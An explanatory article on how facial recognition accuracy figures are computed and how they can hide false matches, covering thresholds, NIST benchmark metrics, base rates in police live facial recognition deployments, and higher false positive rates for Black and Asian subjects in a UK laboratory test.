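# Accuracy figures and the harm of false positives in identification systems

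## How identification systems work and what an accuracy figure counts

Identification systems compare a trace of an unknown person, such as a photograph, a fingerprint or a DNA sample, with stored records of known people, and report who the unknown person may be. Police forces use them to find suspects and missing people, and some border agencies and shops use them too. Facial recognition has the fullest public record of tests and mistakes. A false positive, or false match, occurs when the system wrongly reports that an image shows a particular person. This mistake matters most to bystanders because police may then stop, question or arrest someone who had nothing to do with the case.

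Defenders of identification systems often cite a single accuracy figure. *Why We Shouldn’t Trust Facial Recognition’s Glowing Test Scores* (Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher, 2025) puts the best such figures at 99.95%. A figure like this can be correct, but it cannot show how many innocent people the system matches, which groups they belong to, what happens to them afterwards, or whether a human check catches the error. Understanding these limits requires knowing what the software does in a search and exactly what the testers counted.

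### One search, step by step

A search starts with a probe image, a picture of the unknown person, such as a still from a CCTV camera. A neural network turns the face in it into a long list of numbers called a representation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) describes how developers train such a network. They feed it pairs of photographs and adjust its parameters, usually tens of millions of them, so that two pictures of one person get a higher similarity score and pictures of two different people get a lower one. Once the network has trained on enough pairs, its representation of a face changes little with lighting, viewpoint or a few years of ageing, and it also works for faces that were not in the training data.

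The reference database holds a representation of the same kind for every known person. In the simplest design, the software compares the probe with each of them and computes a similarity score, so a database of a million people yields a million scores. The software reports a match for every score above a set value, called the match threshold. If no score is that high, the search returns no candidates. Otherwise the user gets a candidate list, ranked by score. Some products also show a confidence level beside each name, but the Federation of American Scientists points out that this number may not correspond to the true probability that the match is right.

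Somebody has to choose the threshold. Raising it reduces false matches but makes the system miss more of the people it should find, and lowering it does the reverse. No setting removes both errors, because the scores of true and false matches overlap. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main public test of these systems, found that in at least 5% of images, the software often ranked the right person first but with a score too weak to distinguish true matches from false ones (NIST, 2019).

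A dispute over Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition product, showed how much the choice of threshold matters. The American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of members of Congress through the software, which matched 28 of them to mugshots of other people. The testers had left the threshold at the default of 80%. Amazon replied that its documentation recommended 99% for law enforcement. That was a fair objection, but a police force that kept the default would also have been running the software at 80%.

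*Live Facial Recognition*, a paper by Essex Police, describes how the English force set up its street cameras. The force runs its software at a threshold of 55. Lowering it to 51 would have raised identifications by 1.7% and the proportion of false alarms by 0.23%, but the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, Paul Taylor, advised that the gain was not necessarily worth it. He also advised against going above 55, because the system would then miss offenders who threaten the public. Choosing a threshold therefore requires people to judge how many missed offenders they would accept to avoid one false alarm.

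### Verification, identification and the three police uses

Unlocking a phone and passing through a passport gate both use verification, or one-to-one matching. The user claims an identity, and the system makes one comparison to accept or reject the claim. In identification, or one-to-many matching, nobody has claimed an identity, so the software compares the image of the unknown person, called the probe, with everyone in the database. A false match in verification lets an impostor in, while a false match in identification attaches an innocent person's name to somebody else's face. A larger database creates more chances for this second error.

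*Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a factsheet from the Home Office, the United Kingdom's interior ministry, describes the three ways UK police use identification.

Police use retrospective facial recognition after an event to compare an image from CCTV, a phone, a doorbell camera or social media with photographs taken on arrest. Forces run more than 25,000 such searches a month on the Police National Database. A trained operator looks through the results, and an investigating officer reviews any match the operator confirms.

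In live facial recognition, cameras scan people's faces as they walk past and the system compares them with a watchlist, a reference database drawn up for that deployment. An officer at the scene decides how to respond to an alert. Thirteen police forces had used live facial recognition by November 2025.

Officer-initiated recognition (the Home Office calls it "operator initiated") uses a phone app. An officer who is already dealing with someone photographs them to check who they are, without an arrest. South Wales and Gwent police use the app.

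A false match in a retrospective search puts the wrong name on an operator's screen, where it may stay for days before anyone acts on it or discards it. In a live system, a false match sends an officer towards a passer-by within moments.

### Ten searches, two systems

Testers call a search mated if the person in the probe is in the database and non-mated if not. The correct result is that person's name in a mated search and no name in a non-mated search. In the invented example in the table below, two systems run the same ten probes against the same database of 1,000 people, and each reports at most one name per search.

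| Search | Person in the database? | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Right person | Right person |
| 2 | Yes | Right person | Right person |
| 3 | Yes | Right person | Right person |
| 4 | Yes | No match (a miss) | Right person |
| 5 | Yes | No match (a miss) | Right person |
| 6 | No | No match | No match |
| 7 | No | No match | No match |
| 8 | No | No match | No match |
| 9 | No | No match | Innocent person matched |
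| 10 | No | No match | Innocent person matched |

Each system gets eight of ten searches right, so each is 80% accurate. System A misses two people it should find but never matches an innocent person. System B finds everyone it should but also matches two innocent people, in searches 9 and 10. B may be the better tool for locating a missing child, but if a match leads to an arrest, its errors could get two innocent people arrested. The accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between missed people and false matches.

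The standard measures pull the two systems apart. The false match rate here uses the 5,000 comparisons in the five non-mated searches.

| Measure | Formula | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct results ÷ all searches | 8/10 = 80% | 8/10 = 80% |
| True positive identification rate (TPIR) | Mated searches that return the right person ÷ all mated searches | 3/5 = 60% | 5/5 = 100% |
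| False positive identification rate (FPIR) | Non-mated searches that return anyone above the threshold ÷ all non-mated searches | 0/5 = 0% | 2/5 = 40% |
| False match rate (FMR) | Comparisons of two different people that score above the threshold ÷ all comparisons of two different people | 0/5,000 = 0% | 2/5,000 = 0.04% |
| Precision | Correct reported matches ÷ all reported matches | 3/3 = 100% | 5/7 = 71% |

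Accuracy has a second weakness, which is that it moves with the mix of searches. Suppose that nine searches in ten were non-mated and that both systems behaved exactly as before. A's accuracy would rise to 96% and B's would fall to 64%. TPIR and FPIR would stay put, because each looks at one kind of search only. This is a good reason for quoting the two together, and Essex Police do so, adding that accuracy "cannot be explained by a single figure". (Precision does move with the mix, and it drops sharply when the people sought are rare.)

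Even together, TPIR and FPIR miss one kind of false match. In a mated search, the right person may score below the threshold while a lookalike scores above it. TPIR counts that search as a miss, but FPIR covers only non-mated searches, so neither rate counts the match to an innocent person.

### Three meanings of "false positive rate"

System B made two false matches, which are 0.04% of comparisons, 40% of non-mated searches, and 29% of the matches that B reported (two out of seven). People call all three the "false positive rate", and someone who wanted a small number could report only the first, so a rate is close to useless without its denominator.

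The first two are linked by the size of the database. If a database holds *N* people and the errors are rare and independent of each other, then roughly

FPIR ≈ *N* × FMR

For *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, NIST's report on one-to-many searching, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021) ran 331,201 searches for people who were not in a database of 12 million people, which comes to almost 4 trillion comparisons. At a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.0025, there were about 828 false positives. Those same 828 errors can be reported as one in every 400 searches or one in about 5 billion comparisons. According to the report, this conversion strictly holds only for software that searches by making one comparison after another. Not all software does this, and some products also adjust their scores as the database grows.

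The formula shows why a threshold that suits a phone can produce too many false matches in a database search. One false match in a million comparisons is excellent when the phone makes one comparison. At the same setting, a search of 1.6 million mugshots would produce 1.6 false matches on average. If the errors were independent, about 80% of searches for people who aren't in the database would return at least one innocent person.

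The Home Office measures false alerts from live facial recognition per search, counting each passer-by as one search. Its factsheet gives a worst-case rate of 1 in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000 images, and says the rate in practice has been far lower. Because each search compares a face with all 10,000 images, the worst-case rate per comparison would be about 1 in 60 million. Neither rate gives the share of alerts that are wrong, which also depends on how many people on the watchlist walk past the camera.

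### What NIST tests

Most of the headline figures come from NIST's benchmark, which Canmetin and colleagues call central to legitimising the technology's global spread. NIST has split the programme, formerly the Face Recognition Vendor Test, in two, and identity matching now runs as the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* page.

Developers take part voluntarily. They send NIST their algorithm as compiled software, and NIST runs it on photographs they have never had access to, so they cannot tune their products to the test images. Grother and colleagues used six sets of images: frontal mugshots, profile mugshots, desktop webcam photos, visa-style application portraits, and photos from airport immigration lanes and registered-traveller kiosks. None of the sets consists of street CCTV, which limits what the scores can predict about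 police work. The databases ranged from 640,000 to 12 million people. The 2019 edition, also by Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, drew on 26.6 million portraits of 12.3 million people.

NIST scores one-to-many searches in two modes, and much of the confusion about accuracy comes from the difference between them. In investigation mode the threshold is effectively zero, so the software always returns a list of candidates, which a human reviewer is supposed to check. The score records whether the right person, when present in the database, came first. A search for someone who is not in the database (a non-mated search) therefore always returns a list of innocent people, which makes the false positive identification rate (FPIR) 100% by construction. In identification mode NIST raises the threshold until most non-mated searches return no candidates. This suits uses with too many searches for people to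 review, but some true matches fall below the threshold and are missed.

In the 2021 results, limiting false positives made the algorithms miss far more people. With good portraits and 12 million people in the database, the most accurate algorithms in investigation mode missed close to 0.1% of the people they should have found. When Grother and colleagues allowed only one non-mated search in a thousand to produce a false positive, the two best algorithms missed between 3 and 5%, and all the others missed more than 8%. A vendor could therefore have advertised roughly 99.9% or roughly 96% accuracy for the same year's technology, depending on the mode. Grother and colleagues attribute the steep rise to overlapping scores, because poor images and ageing lower the scores of some true matches, while lookalikes and twins raise the scores of some false ones. A few of the apparent false positives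 were errors in the database rather than the software, because one person had been enrolled under two identities.

Those scores are now out of date. By July 2024, the Japanese company NEC had a miss rate of 0.15% at the same false positive rate of one in a thousand, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024).

### What 99.95% measures

The main one-to-many score in NIST's tables is a miss rate. As the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* explains, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that its FPIR is no higher than 0.3%, then measures how often searches for people who are in the database fail to find them. This false negative identification rate (FNIR) equals 1 − TPIR. The Federation of American Scientists reports that in the March 2025 results, the best algorithm had an FNIR of 0.05% on a database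 of 1.6 million mugshots. That is equivalent to a TPIR of 99.95%.

NIST describes the same subtraction in its fingerprint tests, where people call the result a "hit rate", but says it prefers to report the FNIR itself.

The 99.95% is a TPIR, not accuracy as defined by the formula above. In 10,000 mated searches, the algorithm finds the right person in 9,995 and misses the other 5. In 10,000 non-mated searches at the same threshold, about 30 return an innocent person. The 99.95% doesn't count these false positives, although their rate is six times the miss rate that it does count.

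The 30 false matches reflect the 0.3% rate that NIST chose and applied to every developer's algorithm. This makes sense for ranking, because two algorithms can be compared on misses only if they make false matches equally often. But it means the leaderboard ranks algorithms by how often they miss people they should have found. How often a system matches innocent people in use depends on the threshold its owner picks, the size of the database and the photographs. It also differs between groups of people, which a single average cannot show.

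People who repeat an accuracy figure often omit the condition that the person being searched for was in the database. ID Tech Wire reported that NEC's systems "correctly identified individuals 99.85 percent of the time", but that result covers only people who were already in the database. The Home Office is more careful about the Police National Database, saying that the system found the correct match in 99% of searches where there was one to find. Its factsheet gives no figure for searches where there was none.

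A top score also applies only to the algorithm that earned it. At the 0.3% setting, in April 2023, 45 of the 105 algorithms that the Bipartisan Policy Center counted found more than 99% of the people they should have in a database of 1.6 million mugshots. A police force that cites the benchmark without giving the name and version of its own product has not shown how accurate that product is.

### The current leaders

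These are the latest leading results for which the Federation of American Scientists gives a date and a threshold:

| Test | Date | False positives allowed | Best miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, two mugshots | 30 March 2026 | 1 in 1,000,000 comparisons | About 1 in 500 |
| One-to-many, 1.6 million mugshots | March 2025 | 3 in 1,000 non-mated searches | About 1 in 2,000 |

The two thresholds count different things, so the second row does not necessarily show better performance. The miss rate on the mugshot search fell by a factor of five between 2020 and 2025, and NIST has seen errors halve about every two years over several decades.

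Developers have submitted more than 350 algorithms to NIST's one-to-one test, Biometric Update reported. In the one-to-many test, the gaps between developers were narrowing by August 2026 (Singal, 2026, *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*). The following month, TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American newcomer, ranked high in that test (Singal, 2026, *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality*). In October, Singal reported that NIST now requires developers to reach a minimum score in one-to-one verification before they can enter the one-to-many test (2026, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*).

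On 13 August 2026, the French company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had placed first in all of the mugshot searches, including the one against 12 million people. It also said that it had cut its errors in matching visa photos to border photos by more than 40% since its 2025 entry, and that it was in the top tier for fairness in false positives. The announcement contains no miss rate, false positive rate or threshold, so a police force could not use it to work out how many innocent people the product would match.

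## A low false positive rate and the share of alerts that are wrong

The share of alerts that are wrong depends on both the false positive identification rate (FPIR) and the base rate, which for live facial recognition is the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist. In most crowds hardly anyone is on it, so nearly all the faces the system scans could trigger only a false alert.

### The base rate, worked through

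Suppose that 100,000 people walk past a camera and 20 of them are on the watchlist. The system's true positive identification rate (TPIR) is 90%, so it finds 18 of the 20. Its false positive identification rate (FPIR) is only 0.1%, but that rate applies to the other 99,980 people and produces about 100 false alerts. Officers receive about 118 alerts, and about 85% of them point to someone who isn't on the list.

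The same system is 99.9% accurate, since it gets about 102 people in 100,000 wrong. A system that never raised an alert would be more accurate, at 99.98%, because it would miss all 20 people on the watchlist but get everyone else right.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the result for any crowd. If *b* is the base rate, the chance that someone who triggers an alert really is on the watchlist (the precision) is

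Precision = (TPIR × *b*) ÷ (TPIR × *b* + FPIR × (1 − *b*))

Here *b* is 0.0002, so the precision is 0.00018 ÷ (0.00018 + 0.00100), or 15%.

The rule is easier to follow as odds. Before any alert, the odds that a given passer-by is on the list are about 1 to 5,000. An alert multiplies those odds by TPIR ÷ FPIR, which is 900. The alert is strong evidence, but the low starting odds are easy to overlook. They leave the odds after an alert at only 900 to 5,000, or roughly 1 to 5.5.

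An FPIR of 0.1% is not an invented worst case. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), part of the official guidance for British forces, says the false alert rate should be 0.1% or less in most scenarios. A force could meet that standard while most of its alerts were wrong. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, got a better figure when it tested the algorithm that London's Metropolitan Police uses. According to Counter Terror Business' *Research investigates use of Live Facial Recognition in Met*, the TPIR was 89% and the FPIR 0.017% at a match threshold of 0.6. The Metropolitan Police itself now reports a rate of 0.0003% on the street. Here is the same crowd at all three rates, with the TPIR held at 90%:

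| FPIR | Source of the rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Ceiling in police guidance | 18 | 100 | 85% |
| 0.017% | Laboratory test | 18 | 17 | 49% |
| 0.0003% | Metropolitan Police, on the street | 18 | 0.3 | 1.6% |

The base rate argument shows how low a system's FPIR must be for most alerts to be right, but it does not prove that most alerts will always be wrong. In this crowd, the FPIR must be about 0.018% or lower. It would have to be lower still if people on the watchlist were rarer.

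Headline accuracy figures hide the share of alerts that are wrong. Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* gave the system's overall accuracy as 99.9997% after Essex Police had recorded a single false match. That figure appears to be 100% minus the rate of false matches per face scanned, in which case a system that never flagged anyone would score 100%.

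### Eight of 42

The Metropolitan Police tested live facial recognition ten times between 2016 and 2019. Fussey and Murray observed the last six trials from inside the control rooms and reported on them in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). The software produced 46 matches in those trials. Fussey and Murray excluded three that came before officers were in position on the street and one that repeated an earlier match, leaving 42.

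Officers judged 16 of the 42 matches not credible and took no further action. They went looking for the other 26 people, lost four in the crowd, and checked the identities of the remaining 22. The checks proved 14 matches wrong and eight right. Officers therefore verified 19% of the 42 matches as correct and proved 33% wrong, leaving 48% unresolved.

Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, described the system as "81 per cent inaccurate", a figure that counts every unresolved match as an error. Many of the 20 unresolved matches surely were errors (in two of them the software had matched someone to a person of the wrong gender), but Fussey and Murray explicitly warned against counting them all as errors, because nobody can know without an identity check whether a match that officers dismissed was false. Their counts show only that between 33%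 and 81% of the matches were wrong. The true figure is probably towards the top of that range, because even among the 22 matches that officers found convincing enough to act on, 64% were wrong.

### How police and reviewers reached opposite conclusions

The Metropolitan Police rejected the study's findings and said that its technology made a mistake in one case out of every 1,000. Paul Bischoff, a privacy advocate quoted by Verdict, explained that the force had divided its wrong matches by all the faces scanned, while the study's 81% came from dividing them by the matches reported. Both figures can be correct. If 34 of the 42 matches were wrong and 34,000 people had walked past, the errors would be 81% of the matches and 0.1% of the faces.

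Fussey and Murray described a third method, from a review of South Wales Police's trials, which counted a match as false if the human operator rejected it. The London trials can therefore produce at least four error rates:

| What the rate measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong matches per face scanned | The police's own figure | 0.1% |
| Matches that officers rejected | 16 ÷ 42 | 38% |
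| Identity checks that found the wrong person | 14 ÷ 22 | 64% |
| Matches that nobody verified as correct | 34 ÷ 42 | 81% |

The South Wales method is the weakest of these. It counts a match as correct if an officer believed it, so the 14 people whom London officers stopped by mistake would all count as correct matches.

The choice between dividing by faces and dividing by alerts is less one-sided, because each rate is useful to different people. Someone deciding whether to walk down a street with cameras wants to know how likely the system is to flag an innocent passer-by, which is the number of false alerts divided by the number of faces scanned (strictly, only the faces of people who are not on the watchlist, but in a large crowd this makes almost no difference). An officer who has just received an alert needs to know how likely it is that this person is the wrong one, which is the share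 of alerts that are wrong. In 2019 the police used the first rate to defend stops, when the second was the relevant one.

The share of alerts that are wrong can mislead too. It depends heavily on who is in the crowd, so a good system looks bad in a place where nobody on the watchlist goes. Campaigners have generally preferred this measure. Big Brother Watch, a group that opposes police use of live facial recognition, counted 150 false matches among the Metropolitan Police's first 175 matches, which is 86% (the group printed 84.7%).

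### What the newest deployments report

The Metropolitan Police now do well on the campaigners' measure, the share of alerts that are false. The South West Londoner calculated from the force's deployment records that this share fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025.

The force's 2025 annual report, which covers September 2024 to September 2025, counts 2,077 alerts and classes 2,067 of them as true. Its press release, *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (2025), adds that the cameras scanned more than three million faces and that the deployments led to 962 arrests. Officers did not stop four of the ten people whom the system wrongly flagged. They spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each and arrested none of them. (Shaun Thompson, who went to court over being stopped after a false match, was stopped in February 2024, before the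 period began.)

In November 2026 the Metropolitan Police still listed that annual report as its latest. A newer statement, *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, gives 12 false alerts for the previous year, again from more than three million faces and with no resulting arrests.

The force usually runs its cameras from a van. In a pilot in Croydon, south London, it mounted them on lampposts and buildings from October 2025 to March 2026 and made 173 arrests in 24 operations, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that over 470,000 people passed the cameras, or about one arrest for every 2,700 people, a slightly higher yield than in the annual report. The force also reported in *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live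 facial recognition pilot* that crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the same period a year earlier, but that comparison can't show that the cameras were the cause. Neither the arrests nor the fall in crime measures false alerts. If the pilot matched the force's usual rate of 0.0003%, it would have produced one or two false alerts.

Police in Western Australia ran a live facial recognition trial from 22 June to 31 October 2026, with 100 deployments at 43 locations. The Western Australian Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* reports 1,380,882 faces scanned, 292 alerts and 122 arrests. Nine alerts were incorrect. The force reports this as 0.00065% of faces scanned and cites it as evidence of "a high level of system accuracy". The nine errors were also 3% of all alerts, which is still low, and this is the figure that matters to an officer responding to an alert.

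British Transport Police had a very different result at London railway stations, where their cameras had scanned over 330,000 faces by June 2026 and produced one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The total later passed 500,000 faces, at a cost of £320,000, with still only one false match and no arrests directly from the technology, according to Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026).

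| Deployment | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, year to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |
| Western Australia, June to October 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3% |
| British Transport Police, to June 2026 | Over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% |

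The first and last rows have the same false alert rate per face, yet in one almost every alert was right and in the other the only alert was wrong. A single alert is very little evidence, but the lack of true alerts is informative. The Metropolitan Police had a true alert for about every 1,500 faces, and at that rate the stations would have had more than 200. Almost nobody on the railway watchlist may have used those stations while the cameras were running, or the system may have missed them. We can't tell which from alert counts, because there is no record of the people the software misses. The College of Policing says that forces can measure the TPIR only by putting known people, such as their own staff, on a separate test watchlist and counting how often the cameras pick them up.

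The base rate also explains most of the gap between London and Western Australia. The share of alerts that were false was about six times higher in Western Australia, but the false alert rate per face was only about twice as high. The remaining factor of three comes from the lower base rate in the Western Australian crowds, where officers had one true alert for about every 4,900 faces.

### Who decides that an alert was true

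All these figures depend on how police officers classified the alerts. Big Brother Watch says its observers in London have seen people trigger an alert and walk on without being stopped, and that the force has sometimes recorded such matches as true without checking further. Fussey and Murray would have left those alerts unresolved.

Arrest figures help show how much this could distort the Metropolitan Police's result, because they give a rough lower limit on the number of correct alerts. If each of the 962 arrests followed a separate, correct alert, then at least 46% of the 2,077 alerts were right, compared with the 19% that officers verified in the earlier trials. That leaves about 1,100 alerts that the force counted as true but that led to no arrest. Many of these can be explained by routine checks, because the watchlist includes people such as registered sex offenders, whom officers stop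 to check that they are obeying court conditions. But if one in ten of the 1,100 was really a mistake, about 6% of all alerts would be false, instead of the published 0.5%. The system would still be far better than it was in 2019.

The Western Australian count looks more reliable on this point. The force says its officers approached people to verify alerts, and it lists 122 arrests, 146 sex offenders whom officers identified and spoke to, and ten people identified for welfare reasons. If nobody was counted twice, those outcomes account for 278 of the 283 alerts it counts as correct. But the force compiled the numbers itself, and the upcoming evaluation will be internal.

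A true alert can also lead to a pointless stop. At one of the trials in Romford, in east London, the software correctly matched someone who was still on the watchlist even though the criminal justice system had already dealt with their case. Fussey and Murray counted the match as correct, which was right for a test of the software, but police no longer had any reason to stop that person. An arrest also doesn't prove that the software was right. In Soho, an identity check showed that a match was wrong but revealed that the person was wanted for something else, and officers arrested them.

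### Threshold and watchlist size

Part of the improvement since 2019 probably comes from stricter settings. The Metropolitan Police ran the six observed trials at a threshold of 0.55, and Fussey and Murray listed the similarity scores of the matches in Soho and Romford. In the two Soho trials and the first one in Romford, identity checks showed that four matches were wrong, with scores of 0.55, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.59, and that five were right, with scores of 0.56, 0.61, 0.63, 0.68 and 0.69. A threshold of 0.60 would have removed all four errors and lost one correct match. Nine matches are too few to base a policy on, but they illustrate how many of the errors can have scores just above the threshold.

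The National Physical Laboratory's later tests fit this pattern. With a watchlist of 178,000 images, the laboratory found eight false positives at thresholds between 0.60 and 0.62 and none at 0.64 or higher, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. In the same article, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called the tests "a snapshot of a single version of a single system". A police force that updates its software or lowers its threshold can't assume the result still holds.

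Biometric Update's *Met Police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation* reported that the laboratory's figures implied about one false alert per 6,000 faces at a threshold of 0.6 with a watchlist the size of the Metropolitan Police's. The force's published rate for 2024–25 is about one in 300,000, or fifty times lower. A threshold above 0.6, a smaller watchlist, or officers recording a few doubtful alerts as true would explain some of the difference, but the totals alone don't show which of these happened.

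False alerts should grow roughly in line with the size of the watchlist, but whether the share of wrong alerts also grows depends on who the police add. If a force doubles its watchlist in the worked case at an FPIR of 0.1%, and the new people are as likely to walk past the camera as the old ones, the system produces about 36 true alerts and 200 false ones. The share that is wrong stays at 85%, although twice as many innocent people are flagged. If the new people live far away and never pass the camera, there are still only 18 true alerts, and 92% of all alerts are wrong. A force can therefore make its alerts less reliable by adding people who are unlikely to pass the camera, even if the software stays the same.

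This effect is hard to see in the field. Fussey and Murray found no clear relationship between watchlist size and the number of alerts across lists of 306 to 2,401 people, but the length of the trials and the density of the crowds also varied. The College of Policing says that the number of false alerts depends heavily on how many people pass the cameras and less on watchlist size. The list in Western Australia held more than 4,000 people, according to The Greek Herald's *Zempilas backs WA facial recognition trial as police roll out real-time suspect cameras*. Comparing false alert rates between forces is not very informative without also comparing their lists and thresholds.

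### Ten false alerts and a group difference

The Metropolitan Police's system wrongly flagged ten people in 2024–25, eight of whom were Black. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* quotes the force's reply that the figure was "based on a very small sample size" and that any imbalance was not statistically significant. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch called the figure "disturbing".

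A sample of ten is small but can still reveal a large difference. If the ten alerts are independent, a standard 95% confidence interval for eight out of ten runs from 44% to 97%. Whether the force's reply holds therefore depends on what share of the people who walked past its cameras were Black. If half were, chance alone would produce eight or more Black people among ten false alerts about once in 18 tries, and the force would have a fair point. If 30% were, it would happen about once in 600, and chance would be a poor explanation. London's overall population is the wrong comparison, because the force says it sends the cameras to areas with higher rates of crime.

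Even if Black people really are wrongly flagged more often, the cause could be the makeup of the watchlist rather than software that handles Black faces worse. People tend to look more like others of the same ethnic group, age and sex, so a watchlist on which Black people are over-represented would give Black passers-by more potential lookalikes. Knowing the cause would matter to anyone trying to fix the problem, but it would make no difference to the people flagged.

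Ruling out a difference with only ten alerts is much harder. Suppose that 30% of passers-by were Black and that the system falsely flagged them at twice the rate of everyone else. Black people would then make up about 46% of false alerts on average, but a one-sided test at the usual 5% level would miss the doubling about seven times in ten. With so few alerts, a "not significant" result is therefore likely whether the system is fair or falsely flags Black people at twice the rate of others. To distinguish between these possibilities, the police would need many more false alerts, or a controlled test on people whose ethnic group the testers had recorded.

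## How an average hides which groups are falsely matched

The overall false positive identification rate (FPIR) in a test is an average of the rates for different groups of people. If *w* stands for a group's share of the non-mated searches, then for three groups:

Overall FPIR = *w*₁ × FPIR₁ + *w*₂ × FPIR₂ + *w*₃ × FPIR₃

A small group has little effect on the average, even if the system often makes false matches in searches for its members. The average also changes with the mix of people in the test, even if every group's rate stays the same.

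Both effects appear in a test of the German company Cognitec's software, which searches the UK's Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports that, at a match threshold of 0.8, the true positive identification rate (TPIR) was 99.0% and the overall FPIR was 2.7%. But the FPIR was 0.04% when the person in the probe was white, 4.0% when they were Asian (in British police records, mainly of South Asian background) and 5.5% when they were Black. The next table shows the average FPIR weighted first by the ethnic mix of the test's volunteers and then by that of the census for England and Wales.

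| Group | FPIR at 0.8 | Share of volunteers | Points added to average | Share in census | Points added to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 45% | 0.02 | 86% | 0.03 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 26% | 1.04 | 10% | 0.39 |
| Black | 5.5% | 29% | 1.62 | 4% | 0.23 |
| All three | | 100% | 2.68 | 100% | 0.66 |

(The shares leave out people of mixed and other ethnicity, and the last column is subject to rounding.) The average falls by three quarters, from about 2.7% to 0.66%, although the software and each person's risk are unchanged.

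Both averages are correct. If police searched for a cross-section of the population, 0.66% would be the better estimate of the share of non-mated searches that return an innocent person. But when the person in the probe is Asian or Black, the rate is six to eight times as high.

The groups differed much less in the TPIR, which was 99.0% overall. At the same threshold, it was 98.7% for white subjects, 99.2% for Black subjects and 99.4% for Asian subjects, so anyone who checked only how often the software found the right person would have concluded that it treated everyone alike.

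Even the 5.5% rate for Black subjects is an average of two very different rates, 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. Women as a whole had a higher rate than men (3.8% against 1.5%), but almost entirely because of the rate for Black women. Among Asian subjects, men had the higher rate, though that difference could easily be due to chance. Breaking down the results by sex and by ethnicity separately, but not by both together, would not have shown that Black women had the highest rate.

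### How the laboratory ran the test

The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers aged 12 to 76, recruited from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. The photographs were custody-style portraits, phone pictures of the kind an officer might take on the street, ordinary camera shots and selfies. The reference database held about 180,000 real custody photographs from the Metropolitan Police as "filler" images.

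For each of the 3,513 mated searches, the database contained a custody-style portrait of the volunteer in the probe. For the 3,914 non-mated searches, the laboratory removed the volunteer's portrait, so any candidate above the threshold was a false positive.

About 30,000 of the filler images came from each of six groups: Asian, Black and white women, and Asian, Black and white men. The software therefore compared a Black woman and a white man with about the same number of images from their own group. A watchlist with more Black faces might explain why eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts were for Black people, but it can't explain the Cognitec result, which points to the way the software scores faces.

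The gap also depends on the threshold:

| Threshold | TPIR, all | FPIR, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

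Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 raised TPIR by less than one percentage point. At 0.70, more than seven in ten non-mated searches for Black women returned someone else.

At 0.90 there were no false positives for anyone, but the misses became uneven. The software found 97.9% of the Asian subjects it should have found, 91.3% of the white subjects and 86.9% of the Black subjects (83.0% of Black men). A missed match does little harm to the person in the probe, since police fail to identify them, but it may matter a great deal to the victim of the crime.

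### What a small sample can and cannot show

At a threshold of 0.85, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was 1.2% for Black women and 0.0% for white subjects, but the laboratory judged the differences at that threshold too small to be statistically significant. It calls a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time.

Chance remains a possible explanation because the searches came from far fewer people. The test included 60 Black women with roughly ten photographs each, so 1.2% is about seven false positives in nearly 600 searches. If those searches were independent and there were no real difference between Black women and white volunteers, all seven errors would fall on Black women only about once in 11,000 tries. That figure overstates the evidence against chance, because ten photographs of one woman are not independent. If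 she happens to look like someone in the database, several of her pictures may match that person, and her errors are then weak evidence about Black women in general.

The strength of the evidence depends on how many women produced the seven errors. Among the 60 Black women and 168 white volunteers, one person picked at random would be a Black woman 26% of the time. Two people picked at random would both be Black women 7% of the time, and three would all be Black women 2% of the time. By this rough estimate, the result would be statistically significant only if the errors came from at least three women.

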